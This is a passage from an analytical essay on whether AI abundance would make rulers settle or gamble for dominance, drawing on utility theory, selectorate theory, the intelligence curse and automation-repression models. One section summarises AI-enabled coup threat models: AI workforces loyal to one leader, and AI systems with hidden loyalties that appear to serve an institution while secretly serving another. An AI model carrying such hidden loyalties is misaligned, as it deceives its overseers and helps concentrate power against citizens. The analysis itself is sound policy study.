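Drexler acknowledges that logarithmic utility poorly describes how people see very large sums. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario, that income will either stay at $100,000 or rise to $200,000. In the other, it will rise to either $100 million or $200 million. Logarithmic utility treats the two differences as equal, but most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which someone views it, which a context-independent utility function can't capture.

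The argument in the footnote could avoid the scale result. Half of a thousandfold expansion and nine tenths of it might both seem like unimaginable wealth to a ruler looking ahead from today's economy. But a tenth might too, and then the ruler would have little reason to fear a defeat that left the country with that share. The main deterrent would again be the chance of getting none of the expansion, or of losing something other than wealth.

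Drexler's argument requires decision-makers to face what is in effect a single choice about a very large expansion. A series of smaller choices could turn out differently. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, and a ruler might reconsider the settlement before each one. If a failed bid cost only the next doubling, a ruler with logarithmic utility would need a chance of winning of ln(2) / ln(3.6), or about 0.54, at each step, compared with 0.92 for the expansion as a whole. By the fifth doubling, the ruler would be used to being rich and might find the next one as exciting as the first.

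Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reaches a similar conclusion about timing. It considers people who quickly get enough of most goods but whose desire for a few others never weakens. Early on, a bargain that supplies the first kind of goods can give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they want only more of the second kind and are much harder to satisfy. If that is right, rulers would be easier to bring into a settlement before the wealth arrives. But the settlement would still have to last after they became rich, and Drexler's model doesn't explain what would hold them to it.

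### Whether rulers can have enough

The scale result no longer applies if a ruler's wants can be fully satisfied. Take the thousandfold case, with a ruler who would have every material thing they wanted at 100 times their present wealth. The loser's tenth would give them 200 times their present wealth, an equal share 1,000 times and victory 1,800 times. The ruler would be equally content with all three, so even a slight risk of dying in the conflict would be reason enough to settle.

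Most people seem to have limits of this kind. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The highest option was $100 billion, which would have made the respondent the richest person in the world. In 86 percent of the countries, a majority thought $10 million or less would be enough.

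A single question about an imaginary life is weak evidence of what people would want once they had the money. CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, a blog post about the survey, describes economists who responded by citing earlier research as evidence that human wants are insatiable. Between 8 and 39 percent of the survey's respondents, depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get, and they tended to value power and success more than others did. Someone who has spent a career climbing to the top of a state seems more likely than most to be in that group.

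People who run out of ordinary things to buy can find other uses for wealth. Forethought suggests that very rich people would turn to whichever of their desires fades most slowly. They might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or try to own more galactic-scale art installations than a rival. The first two desires could absorb almost any amount of wealth. The third is even harder to satisfy, because only one of two rivals can own more than the other.

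### Rank and command

Economists call something a *positional good* if its value depends on how its owner compares with other people. Being the most powerful person in the world is an extreme example, because only one person can hold that position, however much the economy grows.

Drexler accepts that concern for relative status limits how far abundance can align people's goals. He thinks growth would help somewhat, because large differences in wealth could continue while everyone lived well. In the talk, he imagines billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. But he concedes in the essay that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

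Economic theory supports the concession. In *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003) consider two people with the same tastes in a society with one high-status position and one low-status one. Each person has diminishing marginal utility of consumption, but high status makes extra consumption more enjoyable, perhaps because it gives access to clubs and friends that others can't have. If the two start roughly equal, both will choose to enter a fair lottery in which the winner gets higher status and more to consume. Each would refuse a fair bet over money alone, but they accept this one because they can't split the high-status position.

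The lottery stops being attractive if one person starts far enough ahead, so an equal settlement may leave rivals tempted to gamble for first place. Hopkins (2013) extends the model in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour* and finds that people take more risks when the rewards of rank are more unequal. A settlement might therefore last longer if it reduced the difference between being first and second, for example by giving both countries the same voice in international bodies.

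Growth wouldn't necessarily end this kind of gambling. *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson 2012) defines a person's status as roughly the proportion of the population that consumes less. As families' wealth converges in the model, a small increase in consumption moves a person past many others, so people gamble to get it. The model produces similar risk-taking in societies with very different levels of wealth.

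These models describe households making fair bets. A war between great powers is not a fair bet, because it destroys resources that neither side gets back, so the models don't predict that rulers would fight over rank. But they do imply that diminishing marginal utility alone doesn't guarantee that rulers would prefer a sure share.

Some people also value power when it brings them neither money nor prestige. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, tested this with 1,800 people in six countries. Each participant made a series of choices about how to divide money between two strangers, which the researchers used to find two divisions the participant liked equally well. Participants could then pay to choose between those two divisions themselves instead of letting someone else do it. Since they had no preference between the divisions, and nobody else would know who had chosen,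 anyone who paid was paying only to make the decision.

The researchers could find two equally good divisions for 1,514 participants. Of these, 41.4 percent paid to keep the decision, giving up an average of 8.2 percent of the money they had been given, and another 18.8 percent paid to avoid deciding. People with a stronger taste for power also tended to view authoritarian government more favourably. Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, likewise found that a substantial fraction of people accept lower payoffs for power over others.

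Giving up 8 percent of a small sum is much less serious than risking a war, and the participants were not heads of government. But politics probably attracts people who have this preference more strongly than average, and rewards them for acting on it.

Wintrobe's *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* describes two extremes among dictators. A tin-pot dictator does just enough to stay in office and enjoy the palaces and Swiss bank accounts, while a totalitarian one wants as much power over the population as possible. In Wintrobe's later work, according to a review from the Independent Institute, dictators have a mixture of the two motives. Drexler's argument is strong for a tin-pot dictator, who could buy plenty of palaces with a guaranteed share, but much weaker for a totalitarian one who also wants power over foreigners.

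The earlier calculation can include this motive. Suppose a ruler values supremacy in itself as much as a tenfold increase in wealth. In the thousandfold case, if failure forfeits the whole expansion, the ruler would need about a 0.7 chance of winning, down from 0.92. If the loser would still get 10 percent, the ruler would need a chance of about 0.36, down from 0.73, and further growth would not raise that figure. In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler acknowledges that his payoffs, in which victory is worth only 5 points more than cooperation, may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If victory were worth 300 points instead of 100, a ruler would accept slightly worse than even odds.

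### Whether better defences would be enough

Some rulers may want power mainly because they fear a stronger rival. Drexler argues that countries could achieve *defensive stability*, in which each can protect itself even if its rival has far more resources. A ruler could then let a rival get richer without becoming less safe.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler explains how this would work even if defensive weapons were no better than offensive ones. Advanced AI would let countries build defences in enormous numbers, while inspections confirmed that nobody was building an attacking force to match. *Coercive Cooperation* connects this to an argument the political scientist Robert Jervis made in 1978, that countries have most to fear from each other when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Drexler expects AI to help with both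 problems.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) treat AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence as an open question. They imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. Sensors that found them could look purely defensive to the country that installed them, but would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate.

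Timing is a more serious difficulty. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler expects provably secure software to arrive first, then reliable methods of inspection, then huge manufacturing capacity. Overwhelming defences come last because they depend on all the others. Rulers would probably have to choose between a settlement and a bid for dominance before those defences existed, so they would be relying on a forecast that they could build them in time. Drexler also warns that a country which expected to lose the race might strike first, and that danger would be greatest before the defences were in place.

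Even perfect defences would only remove a ruler's fear of being dominated. That might be enough for a ruler who wants power mainly to stop foreign governments from dictating terms. A ruler who enjoys dictating terms would gain less, since the rival would be just as well protected. Such a ruler might still settle, but only because the rival's defences would make a bid for dominance unlikely to succeed.

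### Rulers who are already rich

Drexler's examples start with people who have little compared with what AI could bring them, but the ruler of a large country can already consume almost anything money can buy. This seems at first to strengthen his case, because if more palaces would add nothing to the ruler's life, the ruler has no reason to risk a war for them.

A guaranteed share would pay for palaces, just as victory would. When neither would improve the ruler's standard of living, consumption gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and motives such as safety, rank, power and a place in history matter more. A rich ruler who mainly wants to stay alive and in office has a great deal to lose from a failed bid for dominance and should be more cautious than a poor one. But if the ruler expected to survive a failed bid with the present position intact, even a modest desire for supremacy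 could make the gamble worthwhile.

Wealthy people's behaviour is some evidence that such motives persist. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires have around $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return. They could give away much more without consuming less, so many of them presumably want their fortunes for something other than consumption, perhaps control of a company or a lead over other billionaires.

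Even with the best doctors in the world, an ageing president today cannot buy some things, such as another thirty years of good health. If AI-enabled medicine could provide those years, a settlement that made this likely would be worth a lot even to a very rich ruler, and victory would not add more years on top of them. The ruler would also have more years to lose by dying in a war.

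## The view that small coalitions prefer spoils they can keep

Drexler's argument concerns what a ruler would personally gain from abundance. But a ruler also has to keep a coalition loyal, and the spoils of victory might help more with that than a treaty that enriches everyone.

The best-known version of this reasoning is the selectorate model, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published in 2002 and expanded into a book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, in 2003. The model is about how leaders divide a budget, so applying it to a bid for dominance requires a further inference, which may be wrong even if the model is right.

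### Why the number of supporters matters

In each round of the model, the leader has resources worth R. She can buy x units of public goods at price p each, and give private goods worth g to each of the W supporters she needs from a selectorate of S people. She spends M = p × x + W × g in total, which leaves a discretionary surplus of R − M.

Private goods cost more as the coalition grows, because the leader has to pay every supporter separately, while a public good costs the same however many supporters she has. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, which she could spend on a public good worth $20 to each person in society. If she needs only 10 supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, both options are worth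 $20 to each of them.

In a society of 1,000 people, the public good in this example would be worth $20,000 in total. A leader with 10 supporters would still serve her own interests by spending the $1,000 on them instead.

The lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* turn this into a rule. If a public good is worth 1 to each citizen, it is worth buying whenever its price is lower than the number of citizens, but the leader will buy it only if the price is lower than the number of supporters she needs. For example, a vaccination programme that cost 1 million and was worth 1 to each of 100 million people would be worth buying. A leader who needed 30 million supporters would pay for it, but one who needed only 1,000 would not.

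In the full model, supporters value both kinds of goods, and each further unit of either adds less than the one before, so the leader provides a mixture. As W grows, public goods make up a larger share of the mixture.

### Why supporters stay loyal for less than a rival offers

The leader also faces a challenger, who can promise to spend all of R on his own coalition. To replace her, he needs to win over at least one of her supporters. Bueno de Mesquita described the challenger's pitch as "rob the palace blind" in a talk from Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022).

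Unlike the challenger, the leader doesn't have to spend all of R, because the challenger can't make a believable promise about what will happen after he takes office. Each member of the selectorate has some *affinity* for each potential leader, such as a friendship or a shared ideology. The challenger learns who has the most affinity for him only after he takes power, and he then fills his coalition with those people. Someone who helped him win has a W/S chance of being among them and otherwise loses all future private goods.

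If the leader needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 1 million, a defector has a 99.9 percent chance of being dropped. If the selectorate has only 2,000 members, the risk is 50 percent. The leader's current supporters know she wants to keep them, so they will accept less from her than the challenger offers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the *loyalty norm*.

The leader spends just enough to make her least attached supporter indifferent between staying and defecting. Leaving out a small term for personal affinity, that happens when

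v(M) = (1 − δ) × v(R) + δ × [(W/S) × v(M) + (1 − W/S) × u(M)]

Here v(M) is what a supporter gets in each round when the leader spends M, v(R) is the challenger's opening offer, and u(M) is the value of the public goods alone, which is all a dropped supporter would get. Patience, δ, is the weight people give to the next round compared with this one, and it lies between 0 and 1.

In a simplified case where supporters receive only private goods and value them in proportion to the amount, the condition becomes M = R × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S). If δ is 0.9 and the coalition is a tiny fraction of the selectorate, the leader spends about 10 percent of R and keeps the rest. If she needs the support of half the selectorate, she has to spend about 18 percent.

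The full model has four main results.

| Change | Leader's total spending (M) | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| The leader needs more supporters (larger W) | Rises | Public goods make up more of it, and the leader keeps less |
| More people have a say in choosing the leader (larger S) | Falls | Supporters are easier to replace, so they and everyone else get less |
| The leader has more resources (larger R) | Rises | Supporters and other citizens both get more |
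| People are more patient (larger δ) | Falls | The leader's advantage in promising future rewards counts for more |

The effects of W and S reverse if the leader needs support from more than about half of the selectorate, but the authors think such systems are rare.

A leader therefore does best when she depends on very few people and can replace them from a very large pool. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that rigged elections with universal suffrage create these conditions. Almost anyone could in principle join the coalition, so its members are easy to replace.

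Supporters have more complicated preferences. They always want a smaller selectorate, because it makes them harder to replace. When the coalition is small, they also want to keep newcomers out, since each new member reduces everyone else's share of the rewards. Once the coalition is large enough, they benefit from further growth because it forces the leader to spend more. In a monarchy, the king and his courtiers may at first agree to keep the court small but later disagree about whether it should grow.

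In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita added a newer result, that long-serving leaders spend less on their coalitions. Leaders gradually drop the people they distrust, so supporters who have survived several reshuffles can feel fairly safe and cost less to keep. A ruler who has been in power for twenty years may therefore need to share less of an AI windfall than one who took over last year.

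### From dividing a budget to choosing one

In the selectorate model, the leader can spend a single pot of money on either private or public goods. A ruler deciding whether to accept an AI settlement is choosing between two pots, and might not be able to spend one the same way as the other. Under the model, the ruler has a reason to refuse the settlement only if it would mainly bring general prosperity, while dominance would bring rents the ruler could hand out.

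An extension of the theory comes closest to this choice. In it, the leader sets the tax rate and citizens decide how hard to work. High taxes discourage work and shrink the economy. Leaders with large coalitions keep taxes low because their own supporters would bear much of the cost. Leaders with small coalitions, whom Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call "reverse Robin Hoods", raise as much revenue as they can. Their supporters lose something from the weaker economy, but these leaders can compensate them easily or exempt them from the tax.

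These leaders accept a poorer country to have more money for their supporters, and a ruler who turned down a generous settlement to compete for AI rents would be making the same kind of trade. But a leader who is good at taxing people could instead accept the settlement and tax the proceeds, so applying the argument to AI doesn't settle which she would choose.

### How small the coalition would have to be

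This example uses invented numbers and ignores taxes. A country has 100 million people, each with an income of 1. A settlement would raise everyone's income to 10. A bid for dominance would have a 50 percent chance of success. If it succeeded, it would yield rents of 10 million, a tenth of the country's present income, which the ruler would divide equally among W supporters on top of their existing income. If it failed, everyone's income would stay at 1.

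The settlement is far better for the country. It adds 9 to each of 100 million incomes, or 900 million in total, which is 90 times the rents from a bid that is certain to succeed. Citizens outside the coalition would gain nothing from victory, so they should all want the settlement.

Supporters calculate differently. A *risk-neutral* supporter, meaning one who cares only about their average income, would compare 10 from the settlement with 1 + 0.5 × (10 million / W) from the bid. The bid is better if W is below about 556,000.

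Most people are more cautious than that. With logarithmic utility, a supporter prefers the bid if 0.5 × ln(1 + 10 million / W) is greater than ln(10). Victory must then bring them an income of more than 100, so W must be below about 101,000. If the chance of success is only 30 percent, the income must be more than 2,154, and W must be below about 4,600.

Many ruling groups are small enough to pass all of these tests. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* gives a ruling party's central committee and a junta's key generals and colonels as examples of winning coalitions, and such groups usually have no more than a few hundred members. An elected president who needed 40 million votes could offer each voter only 0.25 in rents, while each would gain 9 from the settlement.

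The limits on coalition size are proportional to the rents. If dominance yielded 100 million instead of 10 million, a coalition could be ten times as large and still prefer the bid. The country would still be much better off with the settlement, which would be worth nine times the rents.

### What moves the limits

Changing the illustration's other assumptions has uneven effects. The table shows the largest coalition that would prefer a bid for dominance in each case.

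| Assumption | Risk-neutral, 50% chance | Logarithmic utility, 50% chance | Logarithmic utility, 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 556,000 | 101,000 | 4,640 |
| Winning also raises everyone's income to 10 | 1,111,000 | 111,000 | 4,660 |
| Failure cuts supporters' income to 0.1 | 529,000 | 10,000 | 21 |
| Income above 1,000 adds nothing to well-being | 556,000 | 101,000 | No coalition |

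Winning would probably bring some growth as well as rents, because the winner would have the best AI. If victory raised everyone's income to 10, just as the settlement would, the limit would double for risk-neutral supporters but hardly change for cautious ones. Cautious supporters need an income of about 100 or more to justify the gamble, and growth would add only 9.

If victory made growth fast enough, ordinary people would favour dominance too, and the size of the coalition would no longer matter. At a 50 percent chance of success, a risk-neutral citizen with no share of the rents would want the bid if victory raised everyone's income above 19. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is 100.

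Losses from failure matter more to cautious supporters. A drop from 1 to 0.1, which might represent the loss of an official post and its income, barely affects the risk-neutral limit. But it reduces the logarithmic limit from 101,000 to 10,000 at even odds, and from about 4,600 to 21 at a 30 percent chance of success. At 30 percent, a politburo might take a gamble that a central committee might refuse.

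Supporters of a small-coalition ruler have good reason to fear such a loss. If a failed bid brought the ruler down, they would face the same 1 − W/S risk of exclusion that normally keeps them loyal, and this risk is greatest when W is small. So the people who would get the largest individual shares of the spoils may also be the most likely to lose everything else. Failure might not always bring down the ruler, though, and supporters would be more willing to back a bid if the ruler could survive defeat.

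Bounded utility, by contrast, can rule out the bid for coalitions of every size. If a supporter gains nothing from income above 1,000, no income the ruler offers can make up for a 70 percent chance of failure, since that would take 2,154. If the limit is 100, even a coalition of one would refuse to gamble at even odds. A ruler could still tempt supporters by improving the odds or offering something other than money.

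The illustration also unrealistically gives supporters the same starting income as everyone else. Suppose each already has 100, perhaps from a state monopoly. If the settlement adds 9 to their income, as it does for other citizens, they will hardly notice it. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the limit is then about 532,000, close to the figure for people who don't mind risk. If the settlement instead multiplies their income tenfold, to 1,000, the limit is only about 1,010.

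Small coalitions might therefore respond differently to two settlements that were equally good for the average household. A settlement that raised the value of land and companies would multiply the incomes of people who owned a lot of both, while one that mainly provided free medical care and cheap AI services would give rich supporters little they didn't already have. Whether a ruling circle would reject abundance may depend on what its members own.

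### Rents that supporters never see

The illustration assumes the ruler would hand over all the rents, but the loyalty norm suggests supporters would have to accept much less. In the simplified case with δ at 0.9, they would receive about a tenth of the rents. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the limit would drop from 101,000 to about 10,100.

The lecture slides imply an even smaller share. In their version, a successful challenger reshuffles his coalition immediately. If private goods are the only reward, the leader can then keep supporters by paying each of them R/S, however small the coalition. With rents of 10 million and a selectorate of 50 million, each supporter gets 0.2. Even in a coalition of ten, no supporter would risk a settlement worth 9 for 0.2.

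The ruler would react the opposite way, because almost all of the rents would become discretionary surplus. The ruler could therefore have a much stronger motive for the bid than the supporters whose loyalty supposedly explains it. Supporters who preferred the settlement might still go along with the bid, because they could lose their places by backing a challenger who promised to sign the settlement. Their displeasure would matter only if they expected to lose more from the bid than from losing their places.

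A challenger could exploit the disagreement. His promises of private goods are worth little to people he will probably discard, whereas a settlement would benefit them whether he kept them or not. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* derives a similar result for public goods in general. When the price of a public good is higher than W but lower than S, the leader offers only private goods and the challenger offers the public good as well. In a country with few essential supporters and a huge selectorate, politicians outside power might therefore be keener on an AI settlement than the ruler is. (Whether they would stay keen after taking power is another matter, since they would then have the same incentives as the old ruler.)

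The number of supporters is thus a less complete guide to a ruler's decision than the limits in the table suggest. A small coalition makes generous private rewards possible, but whether the ruler grants them depends on how easy the supporters are to replace. A ruler who relied on a few hundred people with rare skills or their own troops would have to share much more than one whose supporters were interchangeable.

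### Whether large coalitions really want public goods

Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* that selectorate theory's core assumptions don't show that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. They argue that this prediction depends on a few modelling choices that the core assumptions don't justify. In simpler models without those choices, they find that leaders of more inclusive regimes may be more likely to provide club goods. They also dispute that the theory unambiguously predicts the *democratic peace*, the tendency of democracies not to fight each other.

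The critique applies to an assumption, stated in a footnote to the 2002 article, that members of the selectorate who can influence the outcome choose as if their choice matters. This is reasonable for one of ten generals, whose defection could bring down the government, but much less so for one of 100 million voters. *Prizes, Groups and Pivotal Voting in a Poisson Voting Game* (Smith, LaGatta and Bueno de Mesquita, 2012) cites an estimate that the average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

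A voter with so little influence will get whatever public goods the winning party provides, however they vote. Public goods therefore give each voter hardly any selfish reason to turn out for the party that offers them. A party might do better with a reward that depends on how people vote, but it can't tell which individuals to reward when the ballot is secret.

The original authors don't seem to have replied directly to Arena and Nicoletti. But two of them, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, were already working on the problem of voters who have almost no influence. Their *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011) proposes a solution in which parties observe how much support each group of voters provides and give prizes to the most loyal groups.

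Smith and colleagues illustrate the idea with three villages of equal size. The winning party will build a hospital in whichever village gives it the most votes. If everyone supports the same party, the villages tie, and each has a one in three chance of getting the hospital. If one villager stays at home, their village falls one vote behind the others and loses its chance. Each person's vote is therefore worth a third of the hospital's value, even though nobody's vote affects who wins the election.

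The influence doesn't depend on a perfect tie. In a more general version, where nobody knows exactly how many voters each group has, a person's influence over the prize falls with the square root of the size of the group. If the group becomes 100 times larger, each member has a tenth as much influence. Influence over who wins the election shrinks far faster unless the parties are exactly balanced. This difference can keep a party in power even when most voters think it is worse than the alternative. The version in *Group incentives and rational voting* (Smith, Bueno de Mesquita and LaGatta, 2017), published after the critique, also allows parties to punish groups.

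This work explains why people in a mass electorate would respond to rewards, but the rewards are club goods, not national public goods. Examples are a village hospital, better street cleaning in a loyal ward and trade rules that favour one industry. On this point, the later work by two of the theory's authors fits Arena and Nicoletti's conclusion better than the original prediction.

The critique leaves the account of small coalitions largely intact for AI. A ruler who depends on a few dozen people can see who is loyal, and each of them knows that their support matters, so they have good reason to compare what they would personally get from a settlement with what they would get from victory. Arena and Nicoletti still emphasize the size of the winning coalition.

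The critique weakens the assumption that a government with a large coalition would accept a settlement because it benefits everyone. Such a government might prefer AI gains that it can direct to loyal groups, for example by putting data centres in friendly districts or giving a favoured industry cheap computing power. An elected leader might campaign for dominance by promising these rewards to selected regions and professions.

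Club goods also affect the calculation, because supporters can share them without dividing them. In the illustration, 40 million supporters would receive 0.25 each from a fixed sum of rents. But suppose victory gave every supporter a service that outsiders couldn't use and that was as good as raising their income to 150. Cautious supporters would then prefer the bid at even odds, whether there were 1,000 of them or 40 million. With a 30 percent chance of success, they would still prefer the settlement.

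Few AI benefits seem likely to meet those conditions. The benefit would have to be enormously valuable and much better than anything the settlement provided, and the government would have to keep it from tens of millions of its own citizens as well as from foreigners. A treatment that added decades of healthy life might be valuable enough, but a government that won power in competitive elections would find it very hard to deny it to everyone who had voted for the other side.

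## The view that AI frees rulers from needing citizens

In the selectorate model, the number of supporters a leader needs is a feature of the political system, but that number also depends on technology. A ruler today needs soldiers who will put down a rebellion, officials who will collect taxes, and workers who produce something worth taxing. If machines could do all these jobs, AI would change how many people a ruler had to please as well as how much wealth there was to fight over.

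### Why rulers have needed citizens

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites agreed to share power and points to several practical needs. Leaders could raise mass armies more easily if they gave soldiers political rights, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Wars were also expensive, and citizens who paid higher taxes demanded votes in return. In the late nineteenth century, factory owners in Britain and the United States came to depend on educated workers, which made universal schooling attractive to people who might otherwise have resented paying for it.

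*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI bit by bit, argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service, and that this would change if AI took over those roles. The argument also applies to autocracies, since even a dictator needs most people to go along with the regime.

Von Knebel acknowledges that history offers few cases and that many things changed at once in each. Rulers also still depend on citizens. Von Knebel doubts that drones will entirely replace military personnel in the near term, and countries still compete for skilled engineers.

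### The intelligence curse

Some writers call the economic part of this argument the *intelligence curse*. The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and leave many of their citizens poor. In a *rentier state*, the government gets most of its income from such a resource instead of from taxing people's work.

Suppose a school costs the government $10,000 per pupil and raises the taxes each pupil will pay as an adult by $50,000. Even a government that didn't care about children would build it. But if AI does the jobs those pupils would have trained for, the government won't collect the extra $50,000. The school would no longer be a good investment, though the government might still build it because parents vote or might riot.

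| Step in the argument | Oil state | State that lives on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few organisations control the source of wealth | Oil fields need heavy investment and have few owners | Advanced AI needs chips, data centres and electricity on a huge scale |
| The government can do without taxes on most people | It collects royalties and export profits | It taxes AI companies and the firms that use their systems |
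| Spending on citizens stops paying for itself | Oil flows whether or not children go to school | AI does the work that educated people used to do |
| Citizens lose bargaining power | A strike outside the oil industry costs the government little | A strike costs little in any industry, and machines could replace soldiers and officials too |

*Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf states. Governments funded by oil have treated their people very differently from one another, so living on rents can't by itself determine what a ruler does.

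### Where the comparison with oil may fail

An oil field keeps its value even if its owner does little, but an AI developer that stopped investing would soon have an obsolete product. Competition might therefore prevent anyone from collecting AI rents without continuing to invest, especially when prices fall as fast as they have recently.

This objection works better against a comfortable AI company than against a comfortable government, because a state that taxes every developer gets its money whichever one is ahead. The developers' constant reinvestment wouldn't do much for citizens either, because it would go into chips and power stations. Competition would protect people more if it pushed prices down so far that AI companies had little profit left to tax. The government would then have to tax something else, and a tax on consumer spending, unlike one on land or electricity, would give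 it a reason to care whether citizens had money.

AI revenue also differs from oil revenue in who the customers are. Oil states can sell abroad, so they don't need their own citizens to buy much. An AI company that sold mainly to households at home would lose sales if those households lost their wages. But it could sell to other companies, the government and the owners of capital, and an economy might produce a great deal for those buyers alone.

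AI looks worse for citizens than oil in two respects. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. People also still have to drill for oil, whereas advanced robots could do even the physical work that AI requires.

However, abundance would let rulers support citizens cheaply even if they no longer needed them. If output grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, giving every citizen today's average income would cost 1 percent of output. A ruler who cared slightly about citizens, or slightly feared them, might be willing to pay that. Von Knebel suggests that elites might provide basic services to strengthen their hold on power, as Gulf governments do now, and that such autocracies could be especially stable because people would support them.

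### A smaller winning coalition

The intelligence curse explains why a ruler might neglect citizens who were never in the winning coalition. AI could also remove people from that coalition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly connects this possibility to selectorate theory, saying that automated armies and bureaucracies could let a leader rely on "a much smaller coalition of supporters". A regime could also make the loyalty of AI supporters permanent more easily, since it could keep replacing them with fresh copies of the same system.

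Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three developments that could let a very small group take or keep power. All three require AI far more capable than what existed at publication, and the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it widely.

- **AI workforces loyal to one leader.** A human army or civil service contains many people who can refuse an order. If AI systems that obeyed only the leader did the same work, those people would no longer be essential supporters, so W would fall. Forethought doesn't expect such loyalty by default, because there would be pressure to make official systems follow the law, but leaders would have reasons to push for it.
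- **Hidden loyalties.** AI systems might appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. A country's official W could then stay the same while the real one fell. The person who benefited need not be the head of state, and Forethought thinks the leaders of AI developers pose the greatest risk here.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives might be the only people able to use the most capable systems. This wouldn't make anyone else's job unnecessary straight away. But a group with a large enough advantage over everyone else could manage with fewer supporters, so W would fall here too.

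When the winning coalition (W) shrinks, the supporters who remain gain proportionally far more than the ruler. Suppose a ruler has revenue of $1 billion and a selectorate of 1 million, in the simplified selectorate model with patience (δ) again at 0.9. With 500,000 essential supporters, the ruler has to spend about $182 million, or $364 on each. With 1,000, the total falls to about $100 million, or about $100,000 on each. The ruler's surplus grows by about a tenth, from $818 million to $900 million, while each remaining supporter receives about 275 times as much as before. These supporters may be less satisfied with the arrangement if they start to worry that AI will replace them too.

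The selectorate model assumes that the leader and the challenger need winning coalitions of the same size, W, but AI might change that. If the army's machines obeyed only the incumbent, the incumbent would need few supporters, while a challenger would still need enough people to overcome the machines. Hidden loyalties in the machines could have the opposite effect, because the incumbent might depend on whoever had built them. So a lower W doesn't always make the incumbent safer.

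Some people would remain essential for longer than others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between people and increasingly capable AI systems. In the model, a small elite that controls what the AI depends on, such as computing power and its supply chain, can stay better off than it was before AI until the systems are nearly independent, even if they don't share its goals. The rest of the population loses its leverage much earlier. A ruler's coalition might therefore include fewer generals and more people who control chips and electricity.

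Something like this may have started in China. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, notes that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new commission overseeing science and technology. The state has also promoted AI firms that follow priorities associated with Xi and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. People who owe their success to Xi could give him an alternative base of support and more freedom in dealing with the established elite. Kaire thinks nobody knows yet how far this has gone.

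Kaire mainly studies dictatorships that opened up their economies. In about half of all autocracies, human rights abuses increased afterwards. Kaire argues that party officials and officers feared losing influence to a new business class, so leaders reassured them by cracking down on the opposition. A ruler who used AI wealth to promote newcomers might have to do the same, and repression would then increase even if ordinary citizens were no more threatening than before.

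### Revolt as the citizens' last bargaining power

People whom the state doesn't need as workers, taxpayers or soldiers can still revolt. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models mathematically how the owners of capital would respond to that threat.

In the model's economy, machines or workers can perform each task. Firms automate a task whenever machines are cheaper, without considering how this affects the risk of a revolt. Automation raises capital owners' share of income and lowers the share of workers, who own no capital.

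A revolt is a coordination problem, because it succeeds only if enough people join. Nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is, and each potential rebel has a slightly different estimate. Leaving out the direct cost of rebelling, the regime survives with probability

P = w / (β × k)

Here w is the wage, which rebels give up, k is capital income per worker, and β measures how strongly that income tempts people to revolt. If β is 2 and workers and owners split income equally, P is 50 percent. If automation then lowers the wage from 1 to 0.8 and raises capital income per worker from 1 to 1.2, P falls to 33 percent.

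In this model, a successful revolt takes everything from the owners, so a state that represents them has to weigh higher profits against a greater chance of losing them. If its only tool is to limit automation, it chooses the level that maximises workers' wages, because extra profits make the owners richer but also make revolt more tempting, and the two effects cancel exactly. Some rulers have restrained technology for similar reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues recount that Elizabeth I told the inventor of a knitting machine it would ruin her subjects by taking away their work.

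The owners' state can also use redistribution or repression. It can tax income and spend the money on a public good that people lose if they rebel. Or it can pay for security forces, which cost a fixed proportion of output and reduce the chance of a successful revolt to a small constant.

### Why the model drifts towards repression

As machines take over more tasks, workers have less wage income to lose by rebelling, so the government has to spend more on them to prevent a rebellion. In the main version of the model, the tax rate approaches 50 percent as the economy becomes fully automated. Repression costs the same fraction of output however automated the economy is, so it becomes relatively more attractive. Repression also lets the owners automate as much as they like.

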